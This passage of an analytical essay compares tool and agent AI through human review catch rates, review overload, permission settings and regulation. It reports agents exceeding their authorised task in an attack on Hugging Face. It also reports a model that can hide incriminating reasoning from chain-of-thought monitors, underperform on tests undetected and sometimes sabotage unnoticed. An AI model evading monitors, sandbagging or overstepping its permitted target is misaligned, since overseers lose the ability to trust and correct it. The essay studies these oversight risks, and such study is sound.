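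h(1 − c) / [h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − r)]

Suppose the planner has learned what reviewers like, perhaps because its developers kept the versions whose plans people approved most often. If the reviewer's catch rate then drops to 50%, five harmful plans get through, and the harmful share of approved plans rises to about 0.53%. The reviewer might not notice, because her rejections fall only from about 59 to about 55.

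The model's most important omission is the size of the harm. Suppose nine of the harmful plans would each cost a hospital £10,000 and the tenth would cost it £100 million. A reviewer who catches only the first nine has a catch rate of 90% but prevents less than 0.1% of the damage. This could easily happen, because people have the most practice at spotting ordinary mistakes.

The model also assumes that the reviewer sees each plan once. If the planner can revise and resubmit a rejected plan, and the reviewer has a separate 90% chance of catching it each time, a harmful plan has a 27% chance of getting through within three attempts. Adding a second, equally good reviewer would let through 1 harmful plan in 100, but only if the two make their mistakes independently. If both read the same misleading report, they will probably miss the same thing.

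Finally, the model assumes that what happens next is what the reviewer approved. That is reasonable when a person carries out a tool's plan, but less so when an agent acts, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Making harmful proposals rarer, by cutting *h* from 1% to 0.1%, helps about as much as the 90% reviewer does. There is some evidence that developers can do this. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none.

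If 48% of proposals were harmful, about 9% of the plans our reviewer approved would be too. But OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so neither figure applies to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a useful improvement but much smaller than a fall from 48% to zero.

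### Could the AI talk the reviewer round?

The catch rate depends partly on how persuasive the AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

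The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

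The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. A hospital could therefore make its planning tool less persuasive by limiting the length of the tool's reports, but a short report has less room for the side effects that the manager needs to know about.

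Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test this. Their AI was instructed to persuade members of the public about politics. A manager who can phone the booking office and ask what a plan would do is in a stronger position than those people were. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. These results make it plausible that the catch rate would fall, but they don't show whether it would fall from 90% to 85% or to 50%.

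### Too many plans to read

A reviewer also needs time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. At the company, a colleague normally reviews each code change before it goes into the product. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of these changes as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

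| Share of changes | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by any person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer went on commenting on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

If our 90% reviewer saw only 68% of the plans, she would catch about 61% of the harmful ones. About 0.40% of the plans that went ahead would be harmful, nearly four times the share with full review. If only the reviews with a written comment caught anything, the share would be about 0.82%, which is hardly better than having no reviewer. That second assumption is too pessimistic, because a person can read a change carefully without commenting on it, and the AI reviewers presumably catch some mistakes too.

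He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to approval, which suggests that reviewers weren't approving them without scrutiny. But reversals only reflect mistakes that somebody noticed, and a hospital can't undo the effects of turning a sick person away.

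He and colleagues connect these findings with older warnings from automation research that people who can't keep up with a machine tend to rely on it too much. They also cite evidence that long reliance on AI can erode the skills people need to check its work. They did not measure whether reviewers wrongly deferred to the AI, so their own evidence for this explanation is indirect.

The model's arithmetic gives another reason to expect over-reliance. The careful reviewer makes the right decision on about 950 of the 1,000 plans, fewer than the 990 or so that somebody would get right by approving everything unread. About 50 of her 59 rejections are mistakes, and her colleagues will probably complain about those. A hospital that judged its reviewers by how often they were right would be encouraging them to approve plans without reading them.

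### Letting the agent run

Some users stop approving individual actions. In early 2026, Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, its programming agent, which then required approval for each action by default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

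Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's account. Some of them may have stopped approving every step and instead watched the agent, stepping in when something looked wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise work that people can undo, but stepping in can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

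Anthropic has since changed the default for most plans to an "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks the agent's actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, a command line that can run almost any program. The 62% includes people who clicked only once, so it overstates how many have abandoned approval.

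Anthropic says research by its own staff and outsiders suggests that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles permission requests. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it may well be true, because even a mediocre automatic check can improve on a user who approves every request.

Claude Code's permissions are a little like the task-by-task autonomy that Karnofsky expected, but a single permission can cover far more than the user realises. Someone who allows every command that begins with "python" lets the agent run any Python program. Auto mode sets such permissions aside because they would let commands skip the classifier.

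### Reading the AI's reasoning

Karnofsky also hoped that a tool would show people how it had reached its recommendation. Language models now offer something like this, because they can write out their working in ordinary language before they answer. People or automatic monitors can then read this working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Investigators learned this way that the Hugging Face agents knew they were exceeding their task, and OpenAI has said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

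However, the model also generates the chain of thought, which may leave out what determined the answer. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

Their caution looks justified, because in September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitors could learn less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and took this to suggest that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

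Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, so they are weak evidence that it hides its plans in normal use. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. But a model that proposes fewer harmful plans may not reduce the number that get through if reviewers also catch a smaller share of them. If a new model proposes 5 harmful plans per 1,000 instead of 10, but reviewers catch 80% of them instead of 90%, one per 1,000 still gets through.

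Karnofsky was right that people could get a useful view of an AI's reasoning. But he imagined that fixed rules would produce that view, whereas a chain of thought comes from the same network whose plans people want to check. Training the network can therefore change the chain of thought as well as the plans, and OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit its models besides reading their chains of thought.

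### Answers that a machine can check

A reviewer doesn't need the reasoning behind an answer if the answer is easy to check. Mathematics has the best examples. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can verify every step. The result of the check doesn't depend on how long or persuasive the proof is, or on how many others are waiting. OpenAI published a Lean proof with each of the ten new results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026.

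On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, and this time only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others.

Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributed the discovery to its own audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the ones without a Lean proof.

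Somebody has to read those manuscripts. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and found seven of them noteworthy and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

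The quality of the writing doesn't help these readers much. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that length and polish no longer separate good papers from bad ones, because AI can supply both without effort. A reviewer who relies on them will approve some bad work. She may also reject good work, since several of the October manuscripts were very badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

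Lean has limits too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe a test in which a user gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

This is wrong, since at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The user asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean. It found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and wrote a different proof of the theorem. Lean accepted that proof, but the user's own argument was still wrong.

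They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. To bound one quantity, the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker statement. Anders Hansen, one of the three, still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But mathematicians who want to build on the paper's arguments have to check them.

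Yudkowsky's warning about proving the right thing also applies to Lean. A hospital could use a computer to check that a rota covers every shift and gives no nurse more than 48 hours a week, but the check couldn't identify conditions the manager had forgotten to include.

Yudkowsky's example of a protein that cures cancer falls in between. A laboratory can make the protein and measure its shape, but finding out whether it cures cancer takes a clinical trial, which is slower and exposes patients to some risk.

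### When approval is more than a formality

Human approval is most useful when the reviewer can check a plan against information that doesn't come from the AI. For example, a manager who asks the booking office how many patients a plan would turn away can catch a harmful plan even if the AI's report is misleading. If she reads only the report, her approval may do little more than determine who is blamed if the plan causes harm.

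She also needs enough time, and some decisions can wait. OpenAI says that its model has proved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, and that the physicists want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. A hospital that receives new plans every hour can't delay each one this way.

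An organization that can't review every plan carefully can choose which ones to review. Suppose a manager has time to read only 100 of 1,000 plans properly, and 10 of the 1,000 are harmful. If she picks plans at random, she will catch about one harmful plan. If a rule sends her the 100 riskiest plans and eight of the harmful ones are among them, she will catch about seven. The rule can be approximate. It could select every plan that deletes records, spends more than a certain amount or changes who receives treatment. Similarly, He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

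The hospital could also measure the catch rate by slipping some plans it knows are bad into the manager's queue. If she approved 10 out of 20, the hospital would know that her approval gave much less protection than it had assumed. But the test would only cover the kinds of bad plan that somebody at the hospital had thought of.

Even excellent review isn't enough when a single mistake would be catastrophic. If one plan in 10,000 is disastrous and reviewers catch 99% of those, they will still approve about one disastrous plan for every million they review. If the damage would be permanent, the AI's owners have to limit what any approved plan can do.

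## Whether tools can improve and compete as fast as agents

Careful review takes time, so a company that insists on it may fall behind a rival that lets its AI act alone. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, gives two reasons to expect tools to lose this competition. Agents get more done because they don't wait for people, and they learn better because they can choose their own data, experiments and computation.

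### The cost of waiting

The first reason relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If that part used to take a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a hospital's program takes nine hours to work out a plan and the manager takes one hour to check it. A program 100 times as fast finishes in about five minutes, but the whole process is only about nine times as fast, because the manager still needs an hour to check the plan. No matter how fast the program becomes, the whole process can never be more than ten times as fast. An agent that skipped the check could start carrying out its plan after five minutes.

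Gwern's example was high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, faster software can at most double the trading speed, which would be ruinous against rivals that have removed the person.

People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, games from about 2007 were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

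Trading and chess suit his argument because everything except the person is fast. Amdahl's law favours tools when the rest of the process is slow. If hiring nurses and opening evening clinics takes three months, a day spent reviewing the plan adds only about 1%. Mistakes also do the most harm in large, slow decisions, so review is more useful there and the delay matters less.

Gwern also argued that customers want results more than advice. For example, they would rather be driven to their destination than get good directions. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them. The agents that companies have released since 2023 support this argument.

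### Learning by choosing

Gwern thought the second reason was more important. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a vaccine spoils, to within a tenth of a degree. It needs roughly 1,000 tests if it picks temperatures at random, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, because each result halves the range. In simple problems like this, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

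A learner that can act also finds examples that nobody would have collected for it. A large set of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a program that only studied those records could hardly learn to grip anything. A program that controls the arm can repeat its best attempt with small changes. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

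Gwern gave a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to only report, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better whenever acting helps. He acknowledged that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. Agents are also harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

However, most of his examples involve very little freedom to act in the world. A program that picks which training picture to study next affects nothing outside the computer. A tool could also recommend each vaccine test and leave a technician to run it. The laboratory would still need only ten tests but would lose time waiting between them, so the argument again depends on how much the delay matters.

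Language models are evidence on both sides. They acquired most of their knowledge from a fixed collection of text, without choosing any of it, which one would not expect from Gwern's argument. But developers then used reinforcement learning to make them good at long tasks, as he would have predicted.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool for the best plan using the available resources, those resources include the tool itself. The hospital's program might therefore recommend that the manager let it run the booking system. She could refuse, but the recommendation might well be correct by the measure she chose.

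### Six careful teams and a seventh

Muehlhauser wrote in his July 2012 reply to Karnofsky that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

If each of seven teams has an independent 90% chance of building only tools, there is only a 48% chance that all of them will. Raising each team's chance to 99% raises the chance that all seven will to 93%, but with 50 such teams it falls to 61%. Real companies' choices aren't independent, because once one company makes money from agents, the others have a reason to follow.

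This is a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but it applies equally to a slow, careful project to build a Friendly agent, because a careless seventh team could overtake that project too. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Karnofsky had never claimed building tools would be enough, only that tools could help people build a safe agent.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that delay could make the seventh team more dangerous. If everyone else spends years improving tools that plan, the first agent will have an extremely good planner from the start. The post discusses speeding up research on agents and slowing down planning tools, so that agents arrive while planners are still weak. This makes sense only if agents are inevitable, because hurrying to build them would give up any chance of preventing them with rules.

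### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed the assumption that rapid progress requires a powerful agent. He observed that AI research consists of tasks. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can eventually do these too, and people can automate them one at a time. AI would then improve faster and faster without any system rewriting itself.

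Suppose a company wants a better translation program. On Drexler's model, it might use several separate AI services:

1. One service proposes 20 changes to the training method.
2. Another trains a small program with each change.
3. A third tests the 20 programs and ranks them.
4. The developers use the best method to train the next translation program, and keep any improvement that would also help the three services.

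Each service finishes its task and stops. The translation program doesn't need to know how to build AI, and because it stays fixed after training, the company can test it thoroughly before release. Drexler called a full set of such services "comprehensive AI services". Since the set would include a service for developing new services, he saw little reason to build an unstable agent that transforms itself.

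He also argued that people could limit delays by monitoring basic research from outside its fastest loop and giving detailed guidance only when developers turn the results into products. He accepted that the advantage of reacting fast gives companies and armies a reason to hand tactical control to AI. But he thought the pressure was much weaker for strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice.

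Drexler accepted that people might build agents. Some of his services are agents with limited tasks, and he warned that the same services could help people build dangerous ones. He argued that AI security services could restrain the seventh team's agent, even if it were superintelligent. Somebody would have to build and deploy those services first, which is a lot to assume of competing organisations.

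He reviewed his predictions four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems, and admitted that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated because one model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a group of services. But general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he wrote that their development "seems likely".

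### How much of the work AI does

AI companies now publish figures that help test these predictions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. He et al. found a similar strain on reviewers at another software company. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure, but neither percentage measures how much faster the research goes. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes that part eight times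 as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times as fast.

In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also published in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

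These findings are compatible, because even if the work that Claude led had taken no time and the other 74% had gone at its old speed, the work overall would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the work they lead themselves, so the actual speedup could be larger. Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and if it keeps rising, the same calculation gives a doubling of speed when it reaches 50%.

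Each of these figures comes from a company that sells the AI in question. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic divided its research into pieces, or whether the pieces Claude led were the important ones.

### Can the improvement sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any increase in researchers or computing power. Their answer depends on a loop. Better AI makes research more productive, research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better AI. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

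r × e × c > 1

- *r* is the percentage by which training efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. They estimate it as 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- *e* is the proportional gain in research productivity when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.
- *c* converts efficiency into capability. They put it at about 6.5, so a 10% gain in efficiency adds roughly 0.65 points to the index.

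The product exceeds 1 only if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *e* has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

Suppose researchers discover a method that makes training 10% more efficient. At 9%, the better AI eventually helps them find another 6% or so, which helps them find another 3%, and so on until the total levels off at about 24%. At 16%, each round would add slightly more than the one before, so the total would keep growing.

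The result is sensitive to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that training efficiency improves tenfold each year. If research effort still triples each year, that estimate lowers the threshold in their formula to about 7%, which AI would already have passed. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing fivefold each year and efficiency only threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. The comparison of 15% with 9% is therefore weak evidence that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think *e* is rising.

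They also explain why an acceleration could stop. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would only become twice as efficient. AI might similarly get much better at research that a computer can score but improve less at other work. Shortages of data, electricity or computing power for experiments could also slow progress. They cite an estimate that experiments and other work outside the final training runs used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

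If researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish, a tool that needs a person to approve each experiment is only slightly slower than an agent. But Anthropic reports that they mostly wait for people to read code, and in that case an agent that needs no reviewer has a large advantage.

### Agents with a research question of their own

If Gwern's second reason is right, an agent will learn more when it can choose its own data, experiments and computation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents almost exactly this freedom. They asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then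 graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had suggested directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats rather than changing the research. None of the dozens of AI reviews recommended acceptance.

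Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same failings. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's writing and may have preferred their own approach. Both companies have since released stronger models. But the experiment still shows that an agent gains little from being free to choose its experiments if it chooses them badly.

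Agents do much better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at well-defined tasks, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. In another experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code and a fixed test determines which versions are kept. This is self-modification, but people chose the test, and parts of the search process stay the same.

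### What kind of self-improvement is this?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't require one program to rewrite itself. AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers can improve AI together, and the process is recursive because each round of improvement helps with the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Each system in a series must help produce a successor that can make the next improvement with less work, or a bigger improvement with the same resources. A company that gets better results only by buying more computers would fail this test.

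AI development in 2026 is best described as organisations improving AI with the help of agents. Claude writes code and leads some projects, but its network doesn't change while it works. Anthropic trains the next model, and people set the priorities and decide whether to release it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says AI progress could stall, continue with people in charge of its direction, or become fully recursive, and it places itself in the second case.

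Drexler was therefore mostly right that improvement comes from many systems and people, not from a single agent transforming itself. But the systems doing this work are increasingly agents, and Gwern was right about that. Drexler also expected separate services with narrow tasks, whereas one general model now does most of those tasks.

Hanson imagined a similar company in *Fund UberTool?*, written during his debate with Yudkowsky. The firm spends millions on a set of tools that help improve each other, and keeps the main improvements to itself. Hanson thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ended quickly, and that at most three in history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy. Unlike his firm, today's AI companies sell access to most of their tools, which helps their rivals improve too.

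An organisation has more chances to catch mistakes than a program that rewrites itself, because people can test each model before using it to build the next. But this protection weakens as AI takes over the testing and review. If Claude wrote the code, reviewed it and led the project, a person who approved the new model would know little more about it than someone who had watched a program rewrite itself.

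### Could rules keep tools competitive?

If agents win because they don't wait for people, a rule that makes every competitor wait would remove much of their advantage. For example, if the law required all hospitals to review each plan, none would lose patients to a hospital that skipped the review. Gwern accepted that regulation could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to use them would always remain.

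Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed rules of this kind in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not very autonomous. He would allow powerful tools but use licensing, strict legal liability and limits on computing power to keep companies from combining all three properties.

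Liability could change which design is profitable. Suppose an agent would earn a company £10 million a year more than a tool, but carries a 1% yearly risk of causing £2 billion in damage. The expected damage is £20 million a year, so society would be better off with the tool. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying £200 million, its expected loss is only £2 million a year, and it will choose the agent. Requiring the company to insure against the full £2 billion would reverse that choice. This works only for accidents that an insurer can pay for, which excludes a catastrophe with no survivors to compensate.

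In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face took a narrower approach, ranking systems by how much control the model has over what the program does next. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code beyond any limits that people set in advance. They argued that the risks to people grow with each level, and that developers should not build systems at the highest one. Such a rule would still allow most agents, and enforcing it would depend on what counts as a limit. For example, a coding agent that is allowed to run any Python program is close to the highest level even if its owner considers it restricted.

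Companies and governments mostly did not restrict agency in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses delayed new models but did not limit what the finished models could do alone. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, which also covered running them with the tools that let them act. That pause restricts agency while it lasts, but OpenAI can end it whenever it is satisfied with its safeguards.

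Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed controlling. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, a mild form of the seventh-team problem. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had already called in June for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development worldwide.

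On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

| Measure | Restricts what AI may do alone | Restricts pace |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's proposal | Yes, for general and highly capable systems | Yes, through limits on computing power |
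| Mitchell and colleagues' proposal | Yes, at the highest level of autonomy | Not directly |
| Training pauses in August | No | Yes, for a few weeks |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Yes, temporarily and for its most capable models | Yes, temporarily |
| Amodei's proposals | No | Yes, if companies and governments agree |
| White House accord | No | No |

Slowing everyone down doesn't help tools compete, because agents keep the same advantage if both improve at half the speed. It does give people longer to study these systems and write rules. Only the first two proposals would have a lasting effect on which kind of system is more profitable to build, and no major government has adopted either as law.

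Restrictions on agency are also harder to enforce than restrictions on pace. Inspectors can find the huge data centre needed to train a leading model, but anyone with access to a finished model can turn it into an agent by writing a scaffold. Governments may also abandon such limits when they feel threatened. Gwern notes that the American military had insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones, yet by 2019 its policy papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

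Rules have a better chance where a regulator already oversees the decision. A health authority could require a named person to approve any change to who receives treatment, and check the hospital's records to see whether that person had time to read the plan. No comparable regulator oversees research inside AI companies, where agents could gain the most from working without people.

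## Methods for choosing an approach, and who can apply them

A regulator who wanted to favour one kind of AI over another would need a way to compare them. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky listed four things to judge but gave no method for combining those judgments. Other writers have since proposed methods, and AI companies have begun to judge each system separately, whatever its design.

### Comparing kinds of system

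In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made an early comparison of four "castes" of very capable AI: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, according to *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading guide to the book. In a hospital, an oracle would only advise the manager, a genie would carry out one order and then stop, and a sovereign would run the hospital. Bostrom considered how well people could contain each kind, how much it would need to understand about their wishes, and what would protect people from a foolish operator.

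Oracles are the easiest to contain. People can keep one on an isolated computer, put the same question to several of them, and check any answer that is hard to find but easy to verify. However, the reading notes *From Superinelligence* list two drawbacks. An oracle could give its operator enormous power, and it offers little protection if that person uses it foolishly. A sovereign takes no orders, which removes the risk of foolish ones, but its makers would have to get its goals right the first time.

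Bostrom thought an explicitly agent-like structure could make a superintelligence more predictable and transparent, because designers could keep its values separate from its beliefs. For this reason, he did not simply rank tools above agents. Today's agents lack this advantage because a single trained network contains both their values and their beliefs.

Wei Dai, whose comment on cryptography had influenced Karnofsky, started from the other end in a 2019 post about "success stories" for AI safety. He described five ways the arrival of advanced AI might go well:

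- An AI takes control of the world and pursues human values.
- People use a tool for one decisive but limited act.
- An AI follows its owners' short-term preferences and competes successfully with less safe systems.
- Modest AIs improve people's lives while governments hold back stronger ones.
- AI research assistants help a careful project extend its lead.

Dai then compared what each story requires, such as a lead over rivals, cooperation between governments, or users who can be trusted with power. The comparison shows that "build a tool" can mean very different plans. A tool for one decisive act is useful only to a project that is ahead of its rivals, whereas the modest AIs need no lead but depend on a strong international agreement. The ratings were judgements, and when one commenter wondered whether a "High" should be "Medium", nobody had a measurement to settle it.

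### Hubinger's four criteria

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal on four criteria:

- Outer alignment: would people like a system that perfectly pursued the objective its developers trained it on? An AI that minimises a hospital's recorded waiting time fails this test, because it can do so by turning patients away.
- Inner alignment: does training produce a system that really pursues that objective? A hospital could choose an excellent objective and still get a network that had learned to pursue something else, such as pleasing the people who rate it.
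- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead afford to train the system without losing that lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished system do the work that people want advanced AI to do?

Hubinger included competitiveness because doing nothing is safe in itself but doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) later applied the same two competitiveness tests to systems that only predict.

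"Microscope AI" is the proposal on his list closest to Karnofsky's tool. Developers train a network to predict, and they examine its inside with transparency tools to make sure that it only predicts. They then use the same tools to learn what the network has discovered, and people make the decisions.

Hubinger raised two difficulties that also apply to a planning oracle. A model that can identify the best action probably has to search for good actions, so there may be no clear line between predicting and planning. Keeping a person involved also takes little effort when an AI advises on a few big decisions, but a lot when it has to make thousands of small ones. A tool could therefore be competitive at planning a new hospital but not at adjusting its heating.

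He also considered "STEM AI", which would learn only science, engineering and mathematics. It would know little about people, so it would be worse at deceiving them. But it couldn't help with research on aligning AI to human wishes, one of the main things Karnofsky wanted from a tool.

Hubinger based his ratings on argument, and he often concluded that a question was open. He also restricted the list to systems built with current machine learning, which excludes the hand-designed agent the institute had in mind in 2012 and the international halt MIRI now wants.

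### Three designs compared

His criteria are still useful for comparing a self-improving agent, a planning oracle and Scientist AI. For an agent that rewrites itself, assessing inner alignment has to include checking whether each rewrite preserves its goal. In this table, "experiment" includes measurements of systems and companies, and "opinion" means an argument that nobody has proved or tested.

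| | Self-improving agent pursuing CEV | Planning oracle | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Poor: nobody knows how to write CEV as mathematics (opinion) | Doubtful: a plan can score well and omit what people value, though a reviewer may notice (opinion) | Fairly good: ideal answers show no preference between interchangeable futures (proof) |
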